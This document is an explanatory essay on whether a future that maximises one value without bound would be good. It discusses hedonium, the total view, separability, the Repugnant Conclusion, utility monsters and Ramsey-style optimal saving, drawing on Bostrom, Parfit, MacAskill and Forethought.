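# Would a Future That Maximises One Value Without Bound Be Good?

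## The question and its terms

Many moral philosophers have held that one thing is good for its own sake, and that adding more of it always makes the world better. Jeremy Bentham and the classical utilitarians thought this good was pleasure, with pain counting against it. If they were right, the best possible future would contain the largest balance of pleasure over pain that physics allows, and it would include friendship, knowledge or beauty only so far as they produce pleasure. Another good could replace pleasure without changing the structure of the view. Single-value maximisation means making the total amount of one good as large as possible, with nothing else counting for its own sake. The question is whether a future that did this would be good.

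People who favour the idea usually add that the value grows without bound, meaning that more of it always improves the world. This is a claim about value, so it can hold even though the reachable universe may well cap how much pleasure anyone can make. If there is such a cap, a believer in unbounded value will want civilisation to reach it.

### A part of the good, or a placeholder for all of it

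In 2013 a blogger asked readers to judge whether three feats by a wizard were awesome. In the first, the wizard turns someone into a whale. The blogger's imagined respondent thinks this might be awesome for a day, if they could change back and keep a human mind. In the second, the wizard turns the person into orgasmium, which experiences pure happiness for eternity. The respondent finds this rather lame and would prefer to be the whale, who could at least explore the ocean. In the third, the respondent tells the wizard to maximise awesomeness. The wizard becomes a superintelligent god and creates as much awesomeness as the universe can support, keeping whales, starships, parties and friendship only if they are awesome enough. The respondent agrees that this is awesome.

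Eternal happiness and maximal awesomeness are different sorts of maxima. Most people regard happiness as part of what matters, and a wizard ordered to maximise it would know roughly what to build. The blogger uses "awesomeness" to mean whatever is good, all things considered. The blogger chose the word for its vagueness, reasoning that people who fix on "happiness" might maximise actual happiness, and added that the full procedure for computing awesomeness would be hellishly complex and so far exists only implicitly in human brains. The final "yes" is therefore almost automatic, since hardly anyone would turn down a world with the most of whatever they judge best. But the wizard would not know what to build until somebody spelled out what "awesomeness" covers.

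People disagree when they try to spell out what "awesome" means. One reader asked whether crushing one's enemies is awesome, and another replied that it is for the person doing the crushing. A third had wished for twelve years that a giant mechanical squid would wander by. One finally did, spouting fire, at the Burning Man festival, but after a few days among similar marvels the reader didn't care. If awesomeness depends on rarity, producing more squid would not necessarily produce more of it.

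So the serious dispute is over proposals that name something definite, such as happiness, and treat it as everything.

### One value or several

A committed hedonist will object to the word "part", because on that view happiness is the whole of the good and the other things people prize are only means to it. Hedonism is a form of monism about value, the view that only one thing is good for its own sake. Pluralists hold that several things are, and that none of them reduces to the others or to a master value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* compares the two positions. Monists have done much of the hard work once they have identified the one ultimate value, but they may miss the real complexity of ethical life. Pluralists preserve that complexity, but they have to explain how their different values relate and how anyone can compare them.

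The view in question combines two claims, that there is only one value and that it has no upper limit. The first claim, monism, does not entail the second, since a monist could think that only pleasure is good but that its value levels off after a certain amount. Pluralists can also favour maximisation, since they might give each value a weight and seek the largest weighted total.

Both claims belong to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. It leaves open what anyone ought to do. Someone could believe that a universe full of bliss would be the best outcome and still think it wrong to dismantle an inhabited planet to get there. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the long-term-future research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the general point that a moral view can put a value on every outcome without always recommending the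 best one. The most common axiology in this debate is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

### Wellbeing and hedonium

That sum depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have three main accounts.

Hedonists say that only pleasant experience is good for someone and only unpleasant experience is bad. "Pleasant" here covers the enjoyment of solving a problem or helping a friend as well as that of food and sex. The standard challenge is the experience machine, a device that would give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank.

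Desire theorists say that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever find out. Many parents would rather believe falsely that their child had died than believe falsely that the child was alive and happy, and desire theorists can explain this preference by saying that the parents want the child to be well. The theory is harder to defend in the case of a person whose strongest wish is to count blades of grass and who gets no joy from it.

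Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people, whatever their attitudes toward those things. Typical lists include happiness, knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. A contented hermit who denies that friends would do him any good is an awkward case for this view.

In ordinary life the choice between these theories rarely matters. Money, education and health help people according to all three, and the things on the objective lists mostly make people happier too. Forethought argues that this agreement is an accident of present conditions and would break down for a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings. If such a civilisation filled its territory with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth, an objective list theorist might regard nearly everything of value as lost. If it instead filled its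 territory with people who strive, learn, love and make art, and conscious experience is all that matters, it would have wasted vast resources that could have run happiness machines.

The extreme case of the happiness machine is hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The wizard's orgasmium is the same thing. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the term "hedonium" to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. It also lists a broader term, "utilitronium", for whatever a utilitarian thinks ultimately bears value. For a desire theorist, utilitronium might be a mind whose wants take few resources to satisfy and are all satisfied.

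In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored what hedonium might be like by imagining an AI with hedonism as its final goal and asking what it would leave out for efficiency. Mental faculties that pleasure does not need would waste resources, so the AI might simulate reward circuitry alone, without memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. It might model minds coarsely and skip the lower-level workings of neurons. It might also replace frequently repeated computations with a table of stored answers, or let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. These shortcuts would serve the AI's goal only if its definition of pleasure were correct. If using a stored answer produces no experience, the AI will have filled the universe with something worthless by hedonism's standard.

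According to the forum LessWrong, some people who expect a happiness-maximising AI to produce hedonium consider this a good result, while others find it unattractive and take that as evidence that human values do not reduce to happiness. *Hedonium is AI Alignment* advocates turning the universe into "the densest possible packing of positive valence", where valence measures how preferable a moment of experience is.

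### Intensity, number and duration

A total of pleasure can grow in three ways. A single mind can feel it more intensely, more minds can feel it, or it can last longer. In the simplest model, *N* minds each feel pleasure at a constant intensity *i* for a time *t*, and the total is

*V* = *N* × *i* × *t*.

By this arithmetic, a million minds enjoying one unit of intensity for an hour experience as much total pleasure as one mind enjoying a million units for an hour, or one mind enjoying a single unit for a million hours (about 114 years). The instruction to maximise pleasure gives no reason to prefer any of these very different worlds to the others.

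Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman's essay, stresses that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which need not involve the most intense pleasure possible. It is an open question whether optimised hardware would produce more pleasure by concentrating it in one mind or spreading it across many, so hedonium might be ecstatic or might just as well be mild and very plentiful. If minds share most of their machinery, as in Bostrom's example, it is not even obvious how to count *N*.

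Ethical theories also treat the three directions differently. If each extra year adds less to a life's wellbeing than the year before, then on the total view a small population of extraordinarily long-lived beings would miss most of the available value, as Forethought points out. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. A future of happy but very short-lived beings could then be worse than nothing, however many of them there were.

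A more basic doubt is whether the multiplication means anything. Knutsson asks readers to imagine comparing "fearons", units of fear, with "pridons", units of pride, and asking which a machine could produce with fewer resources. Nobody could answer without knowing how much fear or pride one unit represents, and he suspects that units of pleasure and pain have a similar problem. One proposal takes the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice as the unit. Knutsson replies that a machine built to generate as many noticeable differences as possible might produce huge numbers of them without any experience that people would recognise as especially strong, which might seem like cheating. Some comparisons don't need units. If one world has the same minds as another, living just as long, and each of them always feels better, a hedonist can call it better. But trading intensity against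 number does require units, and a maximiser with limited resources has to make that trade constantly.

### Paths and limiting states

"The best future" can mean a whole history or the condition it ends up in. An optimised path is the course of events that scores highest on a chosen measure over all time. Its limiting state is the condition it approaches as time, scale or optimisation grows.

A future can have a good path and a bad limiting state, or the reverse. A civilisation with a fixed stock of energy might get the most pleasure by using all of it in one brilliant era. Its path would score highest, but its limiting state would be a dark and empty universe. Another civilisation might endure ages of misery before reaching a splendid and permanent limiting state. Someone who looked only at the limiting state would prefer the second civilisation, but someone who added up the value along the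 whole path might not.

The answer also depends on what is being optimised. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Magnus Vinding uses "optimized futures" to mean futures in which technology has reached its practical limits in areas such as computing, data storage and manufacturing. He thinks these futures are at least somewhat probable, perhaps more than 10 percent likely, because agents with almost any goal have reason to want better tools. He estimates that if current growth continued, humanity could reach the limits of information processing within about 250 years. But civilisations with the same perfected hardware could differ in how much space they occupied, what they knew, what algorithms they ran and what they valued. Reaching the limits of technology therefore wouldn't show that history tends towards a particular moral outcome, and Vinding sees no comparably strong pull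 towards one set of values.

### What counts as a good future

People who argue about whether a future would be "good" may be using different tests. The least demanding is whether it would be better than extinction. A second is whether it would be good for those who live in it, and a third is whether it would be close to the best achievable future.

Forethought puts the first and third tests on one scale. Extinction scores 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A near-best future, or "eutopia", scores at least 0.9. The scale is defined by comparing futures with gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

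The essay's own example is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This future is plainly better than extinction and good for its inhabitants. Yet it fails the third test by an enormous margin on a view where value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use. Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a perfect society that filled only our own galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of the achievable value. The common-sense utopia stays within our solar system and achieves far less.

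A future that scores near zero is not necessarily bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor who uses this scale warns against reading low-scoring futures as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

Forethought notes that future people could engineer their preferences, and those of their children, until mediocre circumstances satisfied them entirely. Their contentment would then be weak evidence of how close they had come to the best future.

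A critic of hedonium might think that it is worse than an empty universe, that it is bad for the minds inside it, or only that it falls far short of what the same matter and energy could have supported. The last claim is the easiest to defend, and if it is true, hedonium is not the ideal.

### The kinds of evidence

Formal arguments can show what a ranking of outcomes implies and whether any path is best under it, but errors in their premises carry over to their conclusions. Thought experiments and surveys show what people judge or choose when given a description of a future that maximises one value, which is informative as long as they can picture that future. Clinicians' reports of patients in states of very high pleasure are about the closest thing to direct observation, though they concern human brains, often damaged or drugged ones. In other cases, an organisation pushed one measure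 hard and got something it did not want, usually because the measure was a proxy, a stand-in for the real aim. These cases are better evidence about proxies than about a correctly identified value. Anti-utopian writers have argued about what the pursuit of a perfect society does to the people in it, and some utopian writers have answered that an ideal need never be finished.

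## Why adding up welfare favours one life repeated

Suppose that a happy life makes the world better. A second, equally happy life seems to make it better by the same amount. It is hard to see why the second life should count for less because the first one exists, or because the second person lives in another galaxy or a million years from now. Anyone who accepts this will struggle to find a reason to stop at the thousandth life or the trillionth. This is the simplest argument for a value that grows without bound.

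### From one good life to a sum

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, spells out the assumptions behind this reasoning. He imagines a computer program that takes a possible history of the world, divides it into long periods, scores each one and combines the scores. If a period of good lives is better than a blank one, and dates don't matter in themselves, the program should give equally good periods equal scores. Beckstead borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why dates shouldn't matter. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. Anyone who discounts future harms at 5 percent a year must count the earlier injury as over a hundred times worse, although the two injuries are identical.

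The most important assumption is that what one period adds to history doesn't depend on what happens in the others. To defend it, Beckstead imagines world leaders who decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is worth its cost. Scientists then discover that people in an inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that vast numbers of those people had wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude that the system now matters much less because the universe has already contained so much value. Beckstead claims only that this independence holds by and large, and he lets variety count within a period, which might last 10,000 years. Defenders of hedonium need a stricter assumption, because they have to add up single lives or even single moments.

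Philosophers call the strict version separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it using three populations. If the people in *Z* will exist either way, then *X* together with *Z* is better than *Y* together with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*. Additive axiologies have this property because they give each person a score that depends only on that person's welfare *w*, and then sum the scores:

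*V* = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ).

On a critical-level view, *f*(*w*) is *w* − *c*, where *c* is that view's threshold. The total view is the case where *c* is zero, so *f*(*w*) is *w*. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that critical-level views are the only separable ones, given some standard technical axioms. People who find separability compelling therefore have few alternatives to the total view.

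Tarsney and Thomas compare total and average welfare using a population of ten billion people at welfare 1. Raising them all to 2 adds ten billion units. Creating *n* new people at welfare 1.5 adds 1.5*n*, so on the total view creating them is better once *n* passes about 6.7 billion. If we rank worlds by average welfare, helping the existing people is always better, because it raises the average to 2, while creating new people keeps it below 1.5.

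But the average view starts to resemble an additive one when there are many people whom the choice doesn't affect. If *N* such people have average welfare *a*, adding *n* people at welfare *w* changes the average by

*n*(*w* − *a*) / (*N* + *n*),

which is very nearly proportional to *n*(*w* − *a*) when *N* is much larger than *n*. That is a critical-level view with the critical level at *a*. Tarsney and Thomas think that past humans and animals, and perhaps distant aliens, make the real *N* very large. Rejecting the total view in theory may therefore change less in practice than its critics hope.

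### How large the sum could be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much welfare goes unrealised while the stars shine on empty planets. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. A civilisation with advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from each of them, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Hence

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

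simulated people could live there at any one time. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would then forgo about 10³⁸ human lives, or some 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit everything. By his estimate, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

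The argument doesn't require hedonism. Bostrom allows welfare to include meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as a person's welfare counts the same however many other people are happy and whenever that person lives. He also allows diversity to be part of the good, adding less value as the population grows, as long as some other significant part keeps adding up.

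Bostrom was counting worthwhile lives, but a hedonist values lives only for the pleasure in them. Suppose the happiest few seconds of someone's life come when their partner accepts a marriage proposal. Simulating those seconds on a loop would probably take far less computing power than simulating the years of courtship before them. If only pleasure counts, the computing power used to simulate the courtship would be better used to repeat those seconds.

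### The defence of hedonium

The recent essay that advocated packing the universe with positive valence embraces this kind of result. It argues that people recoil from hedonium because they confuse value with things that usually accompany it. Similarly, someone who has only handled one-dollar bills will choose the taller pile of money and may not see why a shorter pile of hundreds is worth more.

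The author treats the love of variety as a confusion of this kind. Given a choice between ten seconds at a beach and five seconds at the beach followed by five at a waterfall, with every second equally pleasant, most people would choose the change of scene. The author suspects they imagine a small lift when the waterfall appears, although any such lift is already included in how pleasant each second is. By the same reasoning, the author prefers a lifetime of staring at a blank wall, with the highest possible valence at every instant, to an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class life of the same length.

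This is a fair warning about how people read thought experiments. It doesn't prove that variety has no value of its own, since some people may still prefer the waterfall after correcting for the lift.

The essay also offers a more ambitious argument, which starts from the premise that a full account of everyone's experiences describes a scenario completely. Any reason to prefer one scenario to another must therefore lie in the experiences. The author infers that the value of the whole is the sum of the valences, because any interaction between experiences would be a further fact outside them. This doesn't follow, because whether two experiences resemble each other depends only on those experiences, just as the sum of their valences does. Someone could agree that only experiences matter and still think that a thousand different joys are better than one joy repeated a thousand times. Ruling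 out that view requires separability, which needs its own defence, such as Beckstead's asteroid story.

### Spending a hundred units

Given separability, repetition follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources and can create two kinds of life. Poets yield 10 units of welfare for each unit of resources, and gardeners yield 9.9. Spending everything on poets produces 1,000 units of welfare, an even split 995, and spending everything on gardeners 990. Each unit of resources moved from gardeners to poets adds 0.1, and the last transfer adds as much as the first. The total therefore peaks when there are no gardeners, even though they yield only 1 percent less welfare per unit of resources.

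If the two yields were exactly equal, every mixture would be equally good, because the total view treats variety in itself as neither good nor bad. It therefore gives no reason to accept less welfare in exchange for more variety.

Societies today don't face this choice, partly because people need others who differ from them, as poets need farmers. Forethought's draft points out that digital minds could change this, because a civilisation could search for the most efficient design and then copy it perfectly, as many times as its resources allowed. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* similarly concludes that, on any view where value is proportional to resources, some single arrangement must be the most efficient, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a history spanning epochs, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar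 cube.

### Pareto, Anonymity and the identical world

MacAskill's draft also derives a preference for sameness without adding up welfare. It uses two principles that hold in almost all prominent theories of population ethics. Under the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same individuals, one is better than the other if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Under anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare.

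Here is a version of the argument with three people in each world.

| World | Who lives there | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | A poet, a gardener and a mathematician | 10, 9, 8 |
| Variety* | The same three, still leading different lives | 10, 10, 10 |
| Homogeneity | Three identical poets | 10, 10, 10 |

Variety* is better than Variety by Pareto, because the gardener and the mathematician gain and the poet loses nothing. Homogeneity is exactly as good as Variety* by Anonymity, because each has three people at level 10. So Homogeneity is better than Variety, and the same steps work for a trillion people. Switching from total to average welfare wouldn't avoid this conclusion, since Homogeneity also has the higher average. Caring about equality wouldn't either, since everyone in Homogeneity is equally well off.

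Defenders of the two principles appeal to what is good for the people who live in these worlds. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to MacAskill that nobody benefits from the extra variety. *The Reified Referent*, a post on the EA Forum, develops the point with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good experiences, so neither person has any reason to want to switch worlds. The post argues that calling the world with the massage better means imagining a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

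The obvious reply is that nobody experiences a sum either. The post acknowledges that this is puzzling, but argues that a sum at least counts only things that somebody feels, whereas a bonus for variety depends on a relation that nobody feels. That difference is real, but relying on it also affects how we judge equality. The post considers one pair of sealed rooms with welfare levels of 2 and 10, and another with 6 and 6. Nobody in either pair feels any inequality, so a person who dismisses unfelt patterns can't say that the equal pair is better for being equal.

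### What gets repeated if relationships count

Neither principle depends on welfare being pleasure. Welfare could consist of satisfied desires, or of a mixture of knowledge, friendship and achievement, and identical lives would still rank highest. On an objective list theory, for example, the best world might consist of copies of one accomplished and well-loved scholar.

The scholar example raises a difficulty, because someone has to love the scholar. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that people in a monoculture would either be deceived about the world around them or lead duller lives, since they would never meet anyone different. If so, the copies would not have the welfare that the example assigns to them. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up post to *The Saturation View* argued that if relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship with one's own clone is worth less,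 then a maximiser can't just copy the happiest individual. It would have to copy a community or an improved Earth instead. The reader found a universe of improved Earths much less disturbing than a universe of identical people, and thought it not obviously worse than a more varied universe.

So a theory of welfare can determine the size of what is repeated without ending the repetition. If a village uses 20 units of resources and produces 220 units of welfare, it produces 11 units of welfare per unit of resources, more than the poets do. A civilisation with 100 units of resources would build five copies of the village.

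Hedonism may instead favour simulating people who live alone. If each of 1,000 simulated people has to keep track of all the others, their minds must hold 999,000 representations of people in total. A thousand solitary castaways need to represent only trees and rocks. If the castaways could be made to feel as much pleasure, simulating them would probably produce more pleasure for the same amount of computation.

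### How far ordinary uses fall short

In the example of the poets and gardeners, a civilisation that preferred variety would lose at most 1 percent of the achievable welfare. Forethought thinks the real gaps are far larger, because the value that different uses of resources produce per unit is probably fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few cases are so far above the rest that they dominate the total, as with personal wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers.

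Suppose the best use of resources yields 1,000 units of welfare per unit of resources, and a typical good use yields 10. A civilisation with 100 units of resources that puts 1 into the best use and 99 into typical ones gets 1,990 units of welfare. Putting all 100 into the best use would have yielded 100,000. The civilisation's people might be free and happy across many galaxies, but it would still have missed about 98 percent of the achievable value.

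The evidence for such a distribution comes from human experience and is thin. In one survey that Forethought cites, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Forethought doubts that he would have made the trade. Knutsson's problem with units also applies to these reports, since it is unclear what "twice as intense" measures.

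Forethought also argues that even someone who is unsure whether the best uses are far better than typical ones should expect a large gap on average. If there is a 50% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as a typical one, and a 50% chance that it is hardly better, it is about 500 times as good in expectation. So on the total view, even a modest suspicion that something like hedonium is extremely efficient would count heavily in its favour.

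### The monster and the multitude

The most efficient way to turn resources into welfare might be to create one enormous mind or a vast number of tiny ones. Critics of the total view have found both prospects disturbing.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from each sacrifice by others than they lose. If it gets 10 units of welfare from a meal that would give anyone else 1, total welfare is higher when it eats the meal. The same is true of every later meal, so maximising the total could mean letting everyone else starve.

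Total utilitarians can reply that nobody like this exists, because extra resources do less and less for people who already have plenty. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he adds that future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, and it isn't clear that the returns to those would fall sharply. If they don't, utilitarians need another reply. Parfit doubted that anyone could even dimly imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one. If he was right, people may feel that the monster doesn't deserve the resources only because they are picturing a greedy human being.

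Parfit's own problem involves a very large population instead of the monster. According to the Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured these people living on Muzak and potatoes. If ten billion people each have welfare 100, their total welfare is one trillion, and more than ten trillion people at welfare 0.1 would have a higher total.

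Tännsjö's *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion* (2002) defends the ranking. On Petersen's reconstruction in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö argues that even privileged people today have lives only barely worth living, so the crowd's lives would resemble ours and wouldn't be repugnant. Petersen replies that the claim about privileged people is controversial and that Tännsjö makes the wrong comparison. The second objection seems right. The crowd's lives seem less dismal if they are like ours, but that doesn't settle whether enough of them are better than ten billion wonderful lives.

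Other defenders argue that avoiding the conclusion has counterintuitive consequences too. A critical-level view avoids it, since with *c* at 5 every life at 0.1 makes the world worse. But on that view, adding 20 billion people at welfare 4, whose lives are worth living, lowers the total by 20 billion, while adding a billion people in misery at −10 lowers it by only 15 billion, so creating the miserable people would be less bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of responding to the problem and notes how hard it has been to find a theory that avoids it without consequences just as counterintuitive.

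The Very Repugnant Conclusion adds suffering to the Repugnant Conclusion. In MacAskill's example, the total view ranks a billion galaxies of bliss below a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering if the second world also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. In the smaller example, ten billion people at −100 subtract one trillion units. More than 20 trillion people at 0.1 would offset that loss and still exceed the total welfare of the ten billion wonderful lives. Giving suffering a thousand times more weight would only increase the number of people required.

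A total utilitarian can fairly reply that this only ranks two worlds. Nobody with a free choice of how to use resources would create the tortured people, because the same resources could support good lives instead. This reply is weaker where suffering is a by-product of something useful. If the most resource-efficient way to run trillions of mildly pleasant minds also produced some minds in agony, the total view would permit the agony whenever preventing it would lower total welfare.

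### Which premises have to go

People who can't accept these conclusions must reject a premise that leads to them. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal arguments have proved that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires giving up some other principle. In the case of the identical poets, they could reject Anonymity, Pareto or the assumption that if one world is better than a second, and the second is as good as a third, the first is better than the third.

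Dropping Anonymity is not enough to avoid favouring one life repeated. It seems the natural principle to drop, because it makes the kinds of lives irrelevant once their welfare levels are fixed, and a lover of variety thinks the kinds still matter. But suppose that the gardener and the mathematician could themselves have lived the poet's life. Both would have been better off, and the poet no worse off, so Pareto alone ranks the world of three identical lives above Variety.

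MacAskill therefore restricts both principles to comparisons that hold variety fixed, and proposes a theory of value on which each further near-copy of a good experience adds less. He points out that unrestricted Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their effect on someone's welfare. *The Reified Referent* endorses that result and extends it to rare species, since no lizard knows that it is rare. Anyone who thinks that losing an ancient forest could make the world worse, even if everyone alive ended up slightly better off, rejects unrestricted Pareto.

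## Whether an optimised path has a best version or an end state

The argument for repeating one kind of life assumes that there is a best way to use resources. If a value has no upper bound and time never runs out, there may be no best plan, because a better one always exists.

The philosopher John Pollock gave a simple example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock asked when its owner should drink it.

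Suppose that the owner of a bottle of wine will never die, that waiting has no drawbacks, and that drinking the wine in year *n* gives *n* units of pleasure. Whichever year the owner picks, the next one would have been better. An owner who follows this reasoning every year never opens the bottle and gets nothing, which is worse than drinking it in the first year.

How much this matters depends on how the wine improves. If it gives 1 − 1/*n* units in year *n*, no year is best, but an owner who drinks it in year 100 gets at least 99 percent of what they would get in any other year. If it gives *n* units, waiting a hundred times as long always gives a hundred times as much, so no year gives the owner most of what they could get by waiting.

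The puzzle also arises only if time is endless. An owner who will die at the end of year 1,000 should drink the wine that year. Similarly, if the laws of physics limit the pleasure that a civilisation can produce, some plan may reach that limit, in which case the puzzle is no objection to hedonium.

### How Ramsey kept a maximum

A society that invests is in a similar position to the owner, since whatever it doesn't consume now can yield more later. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts forever, with a constant population and an unchanging capacity for enjoyment. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, and called discounting them "ethically indefensible".

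Over an endless future, many plans produce infinite enjoyment, so Ramsey couldn't just pick the one with the largest total. He assumed that the rate of enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss. A community might reach Bliss because more capital would no longer raise its income or leisure, or because its members had no use for more of either. It might also approach Bliss forever without reaching it. Ramsey looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all time.

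This gives the distant future great weight. A community that stays 0.001 units short of Bliss forever has an infinite total shortfall, while one that stays 100 units short for a thousand years and then reaches Bliss has a total shortfall of only 100,000. Ramsey concluded that reaching Bliss, or approaching it quickly enough, is infinitely better than any plan that does neither.

The community still has to decide how fast to go. Ramsey's rule is that at every moment

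rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − current rate of utility,

where marginal utility is the extra utility from consuming one more unit. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple argument for it. Suppose a community that should save £300 this year spends £1 of it. It gains the marginal utility of £1, but it now needs an extra 1/300 of a year to save the full £300, so everything that follows arrives 1/300 of a year late. The cost is 1/300 of the gap between Bliss and the present rate of utility. When the community is saving the right amount, the gain equals the cost.

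Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that earns £500 a year. On his invented scale, spending £200 a year provides 3 units of utility, and reaching Bliss, at 8 units, takes £5,000. At £200, one more pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. If the family saves the other £300, the rule holds, because the amount saved times the utility of one more pound (300 × 1/60 = 5) equals the shortfall from Bliss (8 − 3 = 5). Ramsey acknowledged that £300 was far more than anyone would normally recommend saving.

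### What happens when the ceiling disappears

An example with an exact answer shows how much depends on the ceiling. Suppose that income is proportional to capital and that consuming *c* gives utility

*u*(*c*) = −*c*^(1−*η*) / (*η* − 1),

where *η* is greater than 1 and measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This utility is always negative, but it rises towards 0 as consumption grows, so Bliss is 0. Marginal utility is *c*^(−*η*). If *S* is the amount saved, Ramsey's rule becomes

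*S* × *c*^(−*η*) = *c*^(1−*η*) / (*η* − 1),

which simplifies to *S* = *c* / (*η* − 1). Income is *S* + *c*, or *ηc* / (*η* − 1), so the share of income saved is 1/*η*.

The community therefore saves half its income if *η* is 2, two thirds if *η* is 1.5, and about 91 percent if *η* is 1.1. These shares do not depend on the return on investment or on the community's starting wealth.

As *η* falls to 1, the share rises to 100 percent. Utility is then the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling. Saving everything forever would mean never consuming anything, and every smaller share does worse in the long run than a slightly larger one. There is therefore no best share to save, just as there is no best year to drink the wine. Suppose two communities start with the same capital and earn 5 percent a year on it. One saves 90 percent of its income and the other 95 percent, so the second starts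 with half the consumption of the first. It catches up after about 277 years, and after about 555 years its running total of utility is ahead for good. A community that saves 97.5 percent will overtake the second in the same way, though it takes twice as long.

Discounting future utility restores a best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives the share saved as (*r* − *δ*) / (*ηr*), where *r* is the return on investment, *δ* is the discount rate and *η* is the elasticity of marginal utility. It sets *r* at 5 percent and takes *δ* and *η* from three economists' work on climate change.

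| Economist | *η* | Discount rate per year | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% |

The encyclopedia calls the last result outlandish. Stern's discount rate is just high enough for the problem to have a solution, but that solution requires even the poorest society to live on 2 percent of its income.

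### What the best paths approach

In that example consumption rises forever. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, describes a model in which each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before, until the extra output no longer makes up for wear and tear. If the community discounts utility at a constant rate, the best path approaches the level of capital at which the return on one more unit equals the discount rate. Rich and poor communities approach the same limiting state, and the choice of discount rate determines how prosperous that state is.

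A lower discount rate leads to lower consumption at the start and higher consumption in the end. At a rate of zero, the path leads to the largest net output the community could sustain. At a positive rate, countless later generations miss out on that higher level of consumption, because reaching it would require people alive now to give up too much. Koopmans thought this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

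The earlier saving example shows roughly how much people would give up. Suppose that investment earns 5 percent a year and *η* is 2. The community starts by consuming half of what it could consume every year if it saved nothing, and takes about 28 years to reach that no-saving level. If *η* is 1.1, it starts at 9 percent of that level and takes about 53 years. Many people would live and die poorer to make later people far richer, even though the later people would have been no worse off than them without the saving. Adding up utility can justify this because the losses are temporary and the gains last forever.

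Koopmans didn't think anyone could settle in advance whether such sacrifices were right. In an earlier paper, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), he presented his models as "logical experiments", in which one tries out an ethical principle and looks at the results before adopting it. That seems sensible for such an unfamiliar problem, but the people judging the results belong to an early generation, and they have an interest in finding the sacrifice excessive.

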